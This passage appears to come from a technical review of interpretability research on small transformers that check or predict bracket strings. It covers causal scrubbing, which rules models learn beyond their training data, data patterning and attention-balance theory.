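|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced string | ( | ( | ) | ) | ( | ) |
| Depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share $p_i$ | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unbalanced string | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Depth | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share $p_i$ | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

The unbalanced string has three opening and three closing brackets, so it passes the equal-count test. It fails the horizon test at position 4, where an opening bracket has no matching closing bracket to its right.

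### Which part does which step

The team numbers layers and heads from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the third layer. In their account, head 0.0 computes the shares. Each position attends about equally to itself and to everything on its right, and the head writes nearly opposite vectors for the two kinds of bracket. If these vectors were exactly $v$ for an opening bracket and $-v$ for a closing one, the head's output at position $i$ would be

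$$p_i\,v + (1-p_i)(-v) = (2p_i - 1)\,v.$$

In the unbalanced string, this is $v/3$ at position 4 and $-v/5$ at position 2, so the sign shows where the horizon test fails. The team derived this formula for positions that hold an opening bracket, which is enough for the horizon test because the depth can only drop below 0 at those positions.

The feed-forward parts of the first two layers then turn the shares into yes-or-no answers. At position 1, they check whether the share is exactly one half and whether the string starts with an opening bracket. At every position, they check whether the share is at most one half. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the answer from position 1 to position 0. Head 2.1 collects the results of the horizon test, attending mainly to positions that failed it. On (())(), all three heads should favour "balanced". On the unbalanced string from the table, heads 1.0 and 2.0 should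 still favour "balanced", but head 2.1 should outweigh them.

The team checked this by measuring how strongly heads 2.0 and 2.1 pushed the output towards "balanced" or "unbalanced" on random strings. The results matched the prediction for strings that failed only the check at position 1. But head 2.0 also pushed towards "unbalanced" on about half of the strings that failed only the horizon test, although under the proposed explanation it has no information about that test.

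### Swapping in other inputs

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a model by swapping internal outputs that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. If the output of head 2.0 depends only on whether a string passes the check at position 1, then replacing its output on one passing string with its output on another should leave the loss unchanged.

If the reference string is `)(()`, the method replaces the output of head 1.0 with its output on a random string that also passes the check at position 1, such as `()`. It does the same for head 2.0 with another such string. For head 2.1, it uses a random string that fails the horizon test, such as `((()`. Everything else that feeds directly into the final readout comes from one more random string, because it is irrelevant according to the account being tested. The method then scores the answer against the correct label for the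 reference string, "unbalanced", although the model never processed that string. The team repeated this for 2,000 reference strings.

A more detailed account allows more swaps. If it also specifies where head 2.0 gets its information, the method replaces that head's inputs separately, and so on back to the start of the network. The most detailed version combined activations from up to 51 strings, 42 of them for head 2.1 alone.

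Redwood Research prefers such swaps to ablation with zeros or averages because the model really produces the swapped activations. The swap removes only the link between the activation and the particular input, so it tests whether a component carries relevant information rather than whether the model could do without it.

The score compares the loss after the swaps with two reference points:

$$\text{performance recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}}.$$

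$L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss when the model's answers are randomly reassigned among the strings. An explanation scores 100% if all the swaps it allows are harmless, and should score about 0% if it is unrelated to how the model works.

### What the failures revealed

| Version of the account | Loss | Performance recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no swaps | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
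| A: heads 1.0 and 2.0 run the equal-count test, head 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| B: as A, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check the first bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| C: as B, with the inputs to heads 1.0 and 2.0 specified | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| D: as B, with the inputs to head 2.1 specified position by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| E: as D, with adjusted shares | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
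| C and E combined | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

On such strings the head favours "unbalanced", so the swap can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Adding the first-bracket check cut the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65. Nothing in the 88% score had indicated that a check was missing, and the team found the gap by looking at the heads' outputs.

Under version C, heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely on the first bracket and on head 0.0's output at position 1. Replacing that output with the formula's predicted value plus an error term from another string did not lower the score further, which supports the claim that head 0.0 encodes the share along a single direction. The evidence that heads 1.0 and 2.0 need this output is weaker, because taking the output from a completely random string still gave a score of 84%, only four points lower.

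The horizon test caused the most trouble. When version D took the input to head 2.1 at each position from a different string, the loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61. A single false alarm makes the head reject a string, and if each substitute had a 3% chance of carrying one, a string of 40 brackets would contain at least one about 70% of the time. Some false alarms arose because head 0.0 also attends a little to brackets on the left, so a position can signal a violation elsewhere. Version E accounts for this with a weighted average of the shares on both sides, which raised the score from 77% to 84%.

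Version D's score also rose, to 84%, when the team split the input to head 2.1 into several terms and took each from a different string, even though this made the account more specific. The team concluded that mixing the terms had only diluted the false alarms. They proposed letting an adversary require terms to be swapped together whenever the account permits it.

The combined account also misses at least one route. The team had early evidence that head 1.1 detects some failures of the horizon test and passes this information to head 2.0 through position 1. This could explain why head 2.0 rejects strings it should accept.

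### How good is 72%?

A program that ignores the string and always gives a 26% probability of "balanced" has a loss of 0.57. On the team's scale, it recovers 87% of the performance, far more than the combined account. Only version B is clearly better than this constant guess. Scores on this scale are so high because the model is extremely confident. Shuffling makes about 39% of its answers wrong and raises the average loss to 4.30, so each wrong answer has a loss of about 11, compared with 0.69 for a 50% guess.

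The team acknowledged after publication that they should have included this comparison. They still considered the account meaningful, because a few errors can greatly raise a confident model's loss, and recalibrating its outputs would probably lower it. Accuracy somewhat supports this view, since the combined account classifies 82% of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would get 74%.

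One of the authors later wrote that it had been a mistake to think they knew how to interpret these percentages. The author still considered the measure the most reasonable available, but said the poor scores led the team to abandon interpretability research within months.

Other researchers continued to use causal scrubbing. According to one of its authors, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* drew on it for its search algorithm. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) presents it as a way to validate explanations of neural networks in biostatistics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, names it as one of two popular ways to validate causal claims about circuits, along with interchange interventions, a closely related method that Geiger and colleagues developed separately.

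### Wrong accounts that pass

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tested the method on small hand-built programs whose workings they knew. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and they scored 24 explanations of it that differed only in the order of addition. Correct explanations had a loss of about 0, and the loss was higher for explanations with more wrong steps.

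But the method also gave a perfect score to a false account of a second program. This program added up a list whose last entry was 1 or −1, then wrongly added 2, so its error was always 2. The account claimed that the last entry did not matter. Swapping that entry leaves the error at 2 in half of all cases, reduces it to 0 in a quarter and raises it to 4 in a quarter, so the average is still 2. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* therefore recommends checking the loss on individual inputs. This kind of cancellation is unlikely in the bracket checker, because its loss on random strings is already so close to zero that swaps can hardly improve it.

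A more relevant weakness is that the method cannot distinguish two procedures that give the same results on the test data. Under version B, head 2.1 delivers the result of the horizon test, and any way of computing that result is compatible with this account. Versions D and E rule out more alternatives but score lower. Redwood Research adds that an account can score too well if it omits a component that normally suppresses another.

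### One trained model and one kind of string

All these scores describe one checkpoint, the set of weights from a single training run, on random strings of even length. The team did not test the account on the tricky strings, and they note that the model's behaviour there might need a somewhat different explanation. Few of the random strings pass the check at position 1 but fail the horizon test, as `)(()` does. The average loss is therefore little evidence of what happens when head 2.1 has to override the other two heads.

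The team also did not repeat the analysis on models trained from other seeds. Another model might scan from the left, divide the two tests differently between its heads or, if its training data allowed it, skip the horizon test. Li and colleagues trained bracket checkers that can follow different rules on unfamiliar strings. In these models, the effect of ablating a head on familiar strings was only weakly correlated with its effect on unfamiliar ones. The result of a causal test on one kind of input may therefore not hold for another.

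## Which rule 270 bracket checkers learned

Redwood Research explained how a single bracket checker works. Li and colleagues trained 270 of them on data that fit more than one rule, then tried to determine from each model's attention which rule it had learned.

### Training data that fit two rules

The Nested rule and the Equal-Count rule agree on every training string, so only strings left out of training can show which one a model follows. For example, the Equal-Count rule accepts `())(()` because it has three opening and three closing brackets, but the Nested rule rejects it because the third bracket has no opening bracket to match.

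Li and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 strings of this kind and counted an answer as correct if it followed the Nested rule. Out-of-distribution accuracy is therefore the share of these strings that a model rejects. A perfect Nested model scores 100% and a perfect Equal-Count model scores 0%. Nothing in the training data favours nesting over counting, so a score of 0% does not mean that training failed.

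The training set contains 200,000 different strings of up to 40 brackets, half of them correct, and each model trains on it five times. To make the incorrect strings, the researchers picked every bracket at random and threw away any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The models have one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay (0, 0.001 or 0.01). These choices give 18 designs, and the researchers trained 15 models of each. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training strings.

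### A third rule that nobody planned

The models disagree on the test strings. Li and colleagues mapped the models by their answers to the 1,000 strings, using t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together. Two of the three clusters correspond to the expected rules. The third contains about a dozen models that accept any string that begins with an opening bracket and reject all others. Li and colleagues call this rule the First-Symbol heuristic.

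These models have an out-of-distribution accuracy of about 55%, which is the share of test strings that begin with a closing bracket. Of all strings with ten opening and ten closing brackets, half begin with a closing bracket and one in 11 nests properly. The test set excludes the properly nested strings, which all begin with an opening bracket, so the share that begins with a closing bracket rises from half to $\tfrac{1}{2} \div \tfrac{10}{11} = 55\%$.

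The same models must do something else on familiar strings, because First-Symbol accepts every correct string but also about half of the incorrect ones, so it would score only about 75% there. Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic is a leftover from early training, a "vestigial circuit" that the finished model overrides on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. All the First-Symbol models have one layer and were trained without weight decay, which normally helps to prune weights that a model no longer needs. Many one-layer models that end up with the Equal-Count rule also pass through a period of about 55% accuracy during training. One-layer models saved during such a period almost always judged by the first symbol, but the researchers saved only five checkpoints per model. Two- and three-layer models also pass through this range without following the heuristic, so this accuracy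 alone does not show that a model is using it.

Li and colleagues conclude from the clusters that rule-following is categorical rather than a matter of degree. The one-layer models fit this conclusion well, since 61 of the 90 accept every test string, but the deeper models fit it less well. Only three of the 270 models reject every test string, and only 28 reject at least 90%. Just 53% of the population settled during training at an accuracy of at most 20% or at least 80%. A "Nested" model therefore usually rejects most badly ordered strings, but few such models check nesting without error.

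### Depth and weight decay

| Layers | Behaviour on the test strings | Effect of adding weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal-Count or First-Symbol, never Nested | All models follow Equal-Count |
| 2 | Mostly close to Nested: accuracy peaks at about 90%, and only 2% of models score below 20% | More models follow Nested, and all do at the strongest setting |
| 3 | Anything from Equal-Count to nearly Nested, with the largest group (20 models) below 10% | More models follow Equal-Count |

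One-layer models never learn the Nested rule, plausibly because the nesting test takes two steps in sequence. The model must compute the depth at each position, then check whether any depth is below zero. In Redwood's checker, a first-layer head computes the running shares of opening brackets and a third-layer head collects the violations. A one-layer model can pool information across positions only once, which is enough to compare two counts.

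Weight decay makes models of the same design behave more alike, but it favours different rules at different depths. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training prefers the simplest rule, unless which rule is simplest depends on the network, as Li and colleagues infer. The number of attention heads had no statistically significant effect, but the type of network mattered. The researchers also trained LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. Every LSTM rejected more than 60% of the test strings, so none learned the Equal-Count rule.

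Models also take longer to learn the Nested rule, often settling on it long after they reach 99% accuracy on familiar strings. They can settle on Equal-Count at about the time they reach that level. Accuracy on familiar strings doesn't reveal the later change, so a researcher who stopped training once that accuracy levelled off would find fewer Nested models.

### Initial weights and data order

The 15 models of one design combine five sets of initial weights with three data orders. To compare the effects of the two, Li and colleagues measured the range of out-of-distribution accuracy when only the initial weights changed and when only the data order changed. They used three of the five sets of initial weights so that both ranges covered the same number of models.

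Initial weights and data order affected accuracy about equally. Changing either one often moved accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, and the largest differences exceeded 90 points. When two models differ by 90 points, one nearly always applies the Nested rule and the other nearly always applies Equal-Count. If two such models differ only in data order, they start from identical weights and train on the same strings equally often, because shuffling only rearranges the strings within each pass through the training set. Experiments that vary only the initial weights, like those of Gatmiry and colleagues on sorting, may therefore underestimate the effect of chance.

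Regardless of random seed, one-layer models with weight decay all learn Equal-Count, and two-layer models with the strongest weight decay all learn Nested. Three-layer models vary the most in which rule they learn.

### Attention patterns that predict the rule

Li and colleagues then looked for signs of the rule in the models' attention on familiar strings. They call a bracket a violation token if the string up to and including it has more closing than opening brackets. In `())(()` the depth after each bracket is 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, so only the third bracket is a violation token.

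The models give their answer at the end-of-sequence token, so Li and colleagues measured how much that token attends to each bracket. A head tracks violations on a string if some attention threshold separates all the violation tokens from all the other brackets. They call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds.

Nearly all hierarchical heads belong to one of two types. A violation-detecting head attends more to violation tokens on every string. A sign-matching head attends to violation tokens if the last bracket is one, and to the other brackets if it isn't. In `()))()` the depth ends at −2, so the last bracket is a violation token, and the head attends to all four violation tokens. In `())(()` the depth ends at 0, and the head attends to the five brackets that are not violations. Every test string ends at depth 0, so a sign-matching head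 always attends away from the brackets that make a test string badly nested.

Of the models with a hierarchical head on familiar strings, 81% have the sign-matching type, 9% the violation-detecting type and 8% both. Of the models with either type, 96% follow the Nested rule, but only 68% of the models that follow the rule have such a head. Having one is therefore strong evidence that a model follows the rule, while lacking one is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

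Depth and weight decay already predict the rule fairly well, so the heads might not improve the prediction. To test this, Li and colleagues fitted several predictors on some of the models and tested them on others. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen Nested model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | Random split of the models | New combination of depth and weight decay |
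|---|---|---|
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

If the predictor has already seen models of the same design, knowing a model's design predicts its rule better than examining its attention does. On designs left out of the fitting, the design is almost useless, while attention still helps. The statistics in the last row, which include the largest attention weight and the average position that the head attends to, don't account for nesting, yet they predict the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads do. Attention evidently contains some information about the rule, but using it doesn't require the researchers' account of what the heads track.

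### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues tested whether hierarchical heads carry out the nesting check by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. This reduced out-of-distribution accuracy in models with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads help to find badly nested strings. But it raised accuracy in models with sign-matching heads, which accepted fewer badly nested strings than they did with their usual attention.

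The researchers also flattened one head at a time, because flattening all the heads at once cannot show which head is responsible. The effect might come from other heads that occur alongside the sign-matching ones. Flattening single heads produced the same pattern with smaller effects. Replacing each head's attention with its average over the test strings also gave the same result.

Li and colleagues suggest that the sign-matching heads may be by-products of learning the Nested rule, or that they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are leftovers like the First-Symbol circuit, because weight decay makes sign-matching heads more common. A malfunction would be easy to understand, since a sign-matching head attends to the violations on a familiar string with too many closing brackets but to everything else on a test string.

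The researchers classified each head separately by its behaviour on familiar strings and on test strings. Only 77% of the heads that were hierarchical on familiar strings were also hierarchical on test strings. Ablating heads that were sign-matching on test strings raised accuracy, but ablating heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings tended to lower it, as did ablating violation-detecting heads. The heads used for prediction therefore only partly overlap with the heads shown to oppose the rule.

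The ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average (0.5% in an earlier version of the paper). Across models, its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of only 0.24. Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits explain the small loss.

The training data also suggest a simpler explanation. A model with flattened attention may still have all the information it needs on familiar strings, whichever rule it normally follows. Equal attention to all brackets gives the share that are opening brackets, and that share is enough to classify every familiar string. Wen and colleagues proved that uniform attention also suffices for the related task of predicting the next bracket.

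To see whether the pattern holds elsewhere, Li and colleagues examined 79 larger models, with six layers and about 19 million parameters, that turn English statements into questions. For example, a model should turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" The correct rule is to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, but the training sentences fit equally well with moving whichever auxiliary comes first. In 59 of the models, an early head attends to the main auxiliary, and these models are more likely to move the right verb on unfamiliar sentences. Ablating the heads changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point. As in the bracket checkers, the heads predict the rule but are not necessary for it, though here they do not hinder it. Li and colleagues therefore describe the reversal in the bracket checkers as a proof that such cases exist,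 not as a general result.

### Prediction as a goal, and the case for causal tests

Li and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should judge an account of a model partly by whether it predicts the model's behaviour on unseen inputs. Researchers now mostly judge such accounts by what happens when they intervene on the model's parts. Someone who ablated attention in the bracket checkers and tested only familiar strings would have concluded that attention barely mattered, and would have missed a useful sign of how the models treat unfamiliar strings.

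Li and colleagues draw a comparison with genetics. A correlational study can link an inherited trait such as red hair to a person's tolerance of painkillers, while an experiment that edits a single gene may disturb unrelated processes and give misleading results. They call their position instrumentalist, after the view in philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting observations. On this view, the concept of a hierarchical head is worth keeping if it yields correct predictions, even if the head plays no part in applying the rule.

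The opposing argument starts from the causal claims that interpretability researchers usually make. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that correlations cannot establish that a circuit computes a function or that a head mediates a behaviour. Li and colleagues mostly respect this limit, since they claim only that the heads indicate the rule. But a correlation may also fail outside the population where it was measured. The hierarchical heads predicted less well on new designs, and all those designs were still tiny transformers trained on the same strings.

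Causal analysis can also be a better way to predict what a model will do. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether language models would answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs, in tasks that included symbol manipulation and knowledge retrieval. The most robust predictors were features with a distinctive causal role in the model's behaviour. This is consistent with the bracket result, because a feature can predict behaviour without causing it even if causal features usually predict better.

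The two demands are compatible. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *rigorous interpretation is a form of evaluation*, want interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible as well as predictive. Prediction is also a hard standard to meet. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

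The prediction has no practical use for the bracket checkers, because anyone can run a model on `))((` and check its output. It would be valuable for inputs that developers cannot foresee, but then they may not know which attention pattern to look for either. Li and colleagues, by contrast, knew both candidate rules in advance.

### Changing the data to change the rule

In *Patterning* (January 2026), George Wang and Daniel Murfet used part of the same population to test whether they could control which rule a model learns by changing its training data, without adding any string on which the two rules disagree.

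Their method relies on the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, which is lower when a model sits in a broader basin of good weight settings. If two solutions fit $n$ training examples equally well, Bayesian theory favours the one with the lower coefficient:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Nested})}{P(\text{Equal-Count})} \approx (\lambda_{\text{Equal-Count}} - \lambda_{\text{Nested}})\,\log n.$$

With 200,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 would make the simpler solution about 450 times as probable. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, and Wang and Murfet hypothesize that the two resemble each other.

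The coefficient depends on the training data, so one can try to raise it for the unwanted solution. For this, Wang and Murfet estimated the susceptibility of individual strings, meaning how much the coefficient of a given model would rise if that string became slightly more common. They sampled many small changes to the model's weights and recorded how the loss on the string varied together with the loss on the data as a whole. Under simplifying assumptions, the best way to promote the Nested rule is to give each string extra weight in proportion to

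$$\chi_{\text{Equal-Count}} - \chi_{\text{Nested}},$$

where $\chi$ is its susceptibility in models that follow the rule named. Reversing the sign promotes Equal-Count.

They measured 1,024 training strings in 30 of Li and colleagues' models, all with two or three layers, four heads and a weight decay of 0.001. Then they compared the three models closest to the Nested rule, each with an accuracy of about 91%, with the three closest to Equal-Count. Two kinds of incorrect string stood out:

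- "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(())))`. Adding them should make the Nested solution more complex and so favour Equal-Count.
- "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind and spend at least as much of their length below depth zero as above it, as in `))(())`. Adding them should favour Nested.

Both rules reject all these strings, so the new data still fit both. Wang and Murfet generated thousands of each kind and used them to replace some of the 100,000 incorrect strings in the original training set. For the almost nested data, they replaced 36,600 strings with two copies each of 18,300 new ones. For the almost equal data, they removed 67,100 strings and added four copies each of 19,000 new ones. They then trained 100 models on each of the three data sets, using ten sets of initial weights and ten data orders.

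| Training data | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With almost nested strings | 0.4% |
| With almost equal strings | 49.7% |

All 100 models trained with the almost nested strings learned the Equal-Count rule. With the original data, models had learned either rule, depending on the seed. Changing less than a fifth of the training set was therefore enough to make all the models learn the same rule. The almost equal strings had a weaker effect, and many models still followed Equal-Count. Wang and Murfet attribute this to how common such strings already were. Among 100,000 random strings, about 3,700 are almost equal and about 500 are almost nested, so adding more almost equal strings changes the data less.

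The theory behind the method was less successful than the retraining. Wang and Murfet recalculated the local learning coefficients of 15 of the original models on the altered data. As intended, the almost nested strings raised the coefficient of Nested models and left that of Equal-Count models almost unchanged. The almost equal strings were expected to raise the coefficient of Equal-Count models, but they lowered it in all the models, and most in the Nested ones. The difference between the two solutions' coefficients still moved in the intended direction, but not for the predicted reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that the theory, which assumes tiny changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large.

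They also do not report a control in which they added other difficult strings chosen without measuring susceptibilities, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on their method of selection. They judged the retrained models by out-of-distribution accuracy, which shows that the rule changed but not whether the new Nested models check brackets in the same way as the old ones, or even have the same kinds of attention head.

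## Predicting the closing bracket among several types

The bracket checkers described so far give one yes-or-no answer for a complete string. In the prediction task, a model reads a string from left to right and predicts the next symbol after every bracket. Dyck-($k$, $D$) is the language with $k$ types of bracket and a maximum depth of $D$, where depth is again the number of brackets still open. The string ([{}]) uses three types and reaches a depth of 3:

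| Bracket | ( | [ | { | } | ] | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth after it | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Closing bracket allowed next | ) | ] | } | ] | ) | none |

If the depth is below $D$, an opening bracket of any type may come next, and its type is random in the training data. But at most one type of closing bracket can come next, so researchers score the models only on closing brackets.

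The correct closing bracket is always the partner of the last unmatched opening bracket. Counting the open brackets of each type is not enough to find it, because ([ and [( contain the same brackets but the first needs ] next and the second needs ). An ordinary program keeps the unmatched opening brackets in a list called a stack, adding each new one and removing the latest at each closing bracket. A transformer has no built-in stack, but it can look back at the whole string.

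### A two-layer solution written by hand

Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, showed how to set the weights of a two-layer transformer so that it solves this task. The first layer computes the depth at every position. The second layer uses the depth to find the last unmatched opening bracket, which is always the most recent opening bracket at the current depth.

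In the first layer, each position attends equally to all brackets so far, and the head writes 1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. The average at position $i$ is the depth $d_i$ divided by $i$. After `([{}`, the average is $(1+1+1-1)/4 = 2/4$.

The plain depth would be a poor search key because attention scores are dot products. A position at depth 2 would score $2 \times 2 = 4$ with another position at depth 2, but $2 \times 3 = 6$ with one at depth 3. The first feed-forward layer, with the help of layer normalisation, therefore turns the depth into a direction:

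$$u(d) = (\cos\theta_d,\ \sin\theta_d), \qquad \theta_d = \arctan\frac{d}{D+2-d}.$$

The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the depths are equal and less than $1 - 1/(10D^2)$ otherwise.

In the second layer, position $i$ gives position $j$ the score

$$20D^2\,u(d_i)\cdot u(d_j) + \frac{j}{n} + 2o_j,$$

where $n$ is the length of the string and $o_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The three terms favour equal depth, recent positions and opening brackets. After ([{}, with $D = 3$ and $n = 6$, the scores are:

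| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | [ | { | } |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Score | 171.7 | 182.3 | 168.7 | 180.7 |

The head attends only to the highest-scoring position and copies the type of the bracket there, so the model predicts ]. The recency term matters in strings like [](, where both opening brackets are at depth 1 but only the second is still open.

This solution needs little width, because two numbers encode the depth and about $\log_2 k$ numbers encode the type. But the precision of the arithmetic must increase with the length of the string.

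Yao and colleagues also trained transformers on Dyck-(8,10). Models with at least two layers were almost perfect on strings of up to 700 symbols with all three positional encodings tested. On strings of 700 to 1,400 symbols, only models that encoded position as a single number proportional to $i$ stayed almost perfect. The result supports this choice of encoding, but high accuracy does not show that the models learned the construction.

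Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, found that the attention patterns of their trained models were easy to interpret and compatible with a stack. According to Yao and colleagues, the second layer often attended almost entirely to the last unmatched opening bracket, though less consistently in more deeply nested strings. Wen and colleagues call such patterns stack-like and investigated whether they are the norm.

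### Why matched pairs must cancel

Wen and colleagues first considered two-layer models whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. They asked which second layers could then make perfect predictions for strings of any length.

Suppose a string starts with ( or [, followed by many copies of {}. The next closing bracket must be ) in one case and ] in the other. Let $v$ be what the first bracket contributes to the second head's output, and $c$ what each {} contributes. After $\beta$ pairs, the output is proportional to

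$$v + \beta c.$$

Layer normalisation rescales this vector to a fixed length. If $c$ is not zero, the result moves closer to the direction of $c$ as $\beta$ grows, and the first bracket has less effect on it. The model would then give nearly the same answer in both cases, so a matched pair must contribute nothing to the vector.

For the pair to cancel, the head must write opposite vectors for the opening and the closing bracket, and their lengths must compensate for any difference in attention. These vectors are fixed, but the attention scores also depend on which bracket is attending. So the difference between the two scores has to be the same for every attending bracket. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition:

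$$(a_{i,d} - b_{i,d-1})^{\top}\, W_K^{\top} W_Q\, (b_{j,d'} - b_{j',d''}) = 0.$$

Here $a_{i,d}$ is the first layer's output for an opening bracket of type $i$ at depth $d$, and $b_{i,d-1}$ is its output for the matching closing bracket. The last parenthesis contains the outputs for any two attending closing brackets, as long as at least one bracket is still open after each.

Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including uniform attention, in which all scores are equal. After ([{}, the vectors for { and } cancel, leaving one vector for ( at depth 1 and another for [ at depth 2. If each combination of type and depth has its own direction, the feed-forward layer can identify the type at the current depth, 2, and predict ]. The feed-forward layer therefore selects the bracket from a sum computed by the attention head, whereas in Yao and colleagues' construction the head itself finds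 the right bracket. Wen and colleagues also trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and these reached more than 99% accuracy.

The theorem assumes that the model minimises the squared error at every string length, although the experiments used the more common cross-entropy loss. The proof that balance is necessary requires every bracket to contribute to the second head's output. The proof that balance is sufficient requires linearly independent first-layer outputs and a six-layer feed-forward network after the second head. It also assumes that layer normalisation is placed differently than in standard GPT models. For the standard design, a similar condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

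A second theorem covers models that are only nearly optimal. It limits a matched pair's influence to an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the string length. But it assumes a loss below

$$\left(\frac{q(1-q)}{k^2}\right)^{N}\epsilon,$$

where $q$ is the probability of an opening bracket and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. For two bracket types, a maximum depth of 4 and $q = \tfrac12$, the shortest length the theorem covers is 33, and the bound is about $10^{-40}\,\epsilon$. No ordinary training run reaches such a loss, so the theorem explains why balance helps but guarantees little about real models.

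### Why one weight matrix is not enough

Wen and colleagues make a similar argument about weights. They consider a small transformer with $L$ layers and a wider one with $4L$ layers and random weights. They prove that, with high probability, setting certain random weights to zero and leaving the rest unchanged makes the large network behave almost exactly like the small one. Half of the large network's layers then perform the small network's computation, and the other half, which can be anywhere in the network, only pass on their input.

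For any weight matrix in the large network, one can prune the network to imitate either of two different small transformers and keep the same entries in that matrix both times. So one can't tell from that matrix alone which of the two functions the network computes.

This proves only that such networks exist, not that ordinary training produces them. The argument also does not apply to analyzing all the matrices together.

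### How the trained models attended

Training might favour stack-like attention even though other patterns work. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer and a width of 50 on Dyck-(2,4), using strings shorter than 28 brackets. Each model predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on strings like those in training.

Their attention patterns changed with the random initialisation, the learning rate and the positional encoding. Wen and colleagues report that most patterns were not stack-like, but they did not count them. They measured how much the second-layer patterns differed across 40 initialisations by summing the squared differences between corresponding attention weights. On one test string, the average difference was 2.20 with a positional encoding and 2.27 without. For randomly generated patterns it was 2.85.

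They conclude that different initialisations lead to very different heads, but this measure also depends on how concentrated the attention is. If two heads each put all their weight on a different bracket, they differ by 2 at every position, or by nearly 30 over a string of 15 brackets. Random patterns differ much less because they spread their weight. A value near 2.85 therefore shows only that the heads differ about as much as random, spread-out patterns do. In a further test on unfinished strings, the average difference rose to 11.92 with a positional encoding and 14.51 without, because some models attended mostly to the current position and others to the start.

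When Wen and colleagues replaced the first layer with a fixed table that gave each combination of type and depth its own vector, the average difference between initialisations fell to 0.24. The attention patterns still depended on the choice of table and on the learning rate, and most were still not stack-like. In three-layer models, the first layer attended almost uniformly whatever the initialisation, and the third layer's attention varied the most.

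None of the normally trained models generalised well to strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so Wen and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss. They placed one to four nested pairs in front of a string and penalised any change in the model's predictions for the rest of the string. This brought the models closer to balance and improved their accuracy on long strings. Among models trained on complete strings, those further from balance did worse on long strings. This correlation disappeared when the training strings were unfinished, although the penalty still helped. The penalty trains the whole network to ignore matched pairs, so the improvement may not come from the second head alone.

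Wen and colleagues also show that a tidy attention pattern can be irrelevant to how a model does its task. They trained a one-layer model to copy bracket strings, and its head attended only to closing brackets. This cannot help the model copy an opening bracket, but the model doesn't need the help because the residual stream carries each bracket to the output. They write that their results do not contradict mechanistic interpretability, since researchers can still work out the circuit of a particular model.

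### Simplified models that fail on new strings

Researchers often simplify a head before they interpret it, for instance by reducing its queries and keys to a few dimensions they can plot. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simplified head still behaves like the original. They trained two-layer models with one head per layer and a width of 32 on 200,000 strings from Dyck-(20,10), using three seeds.

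These models did resemble Yao and colleagues' construction. The first layer attended broadly and computed nesting depth, and the second used that depth to find the last unmatched opening bracket. The models were perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, and nearly perfect on new patterns. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, their accuracy was about 75%.

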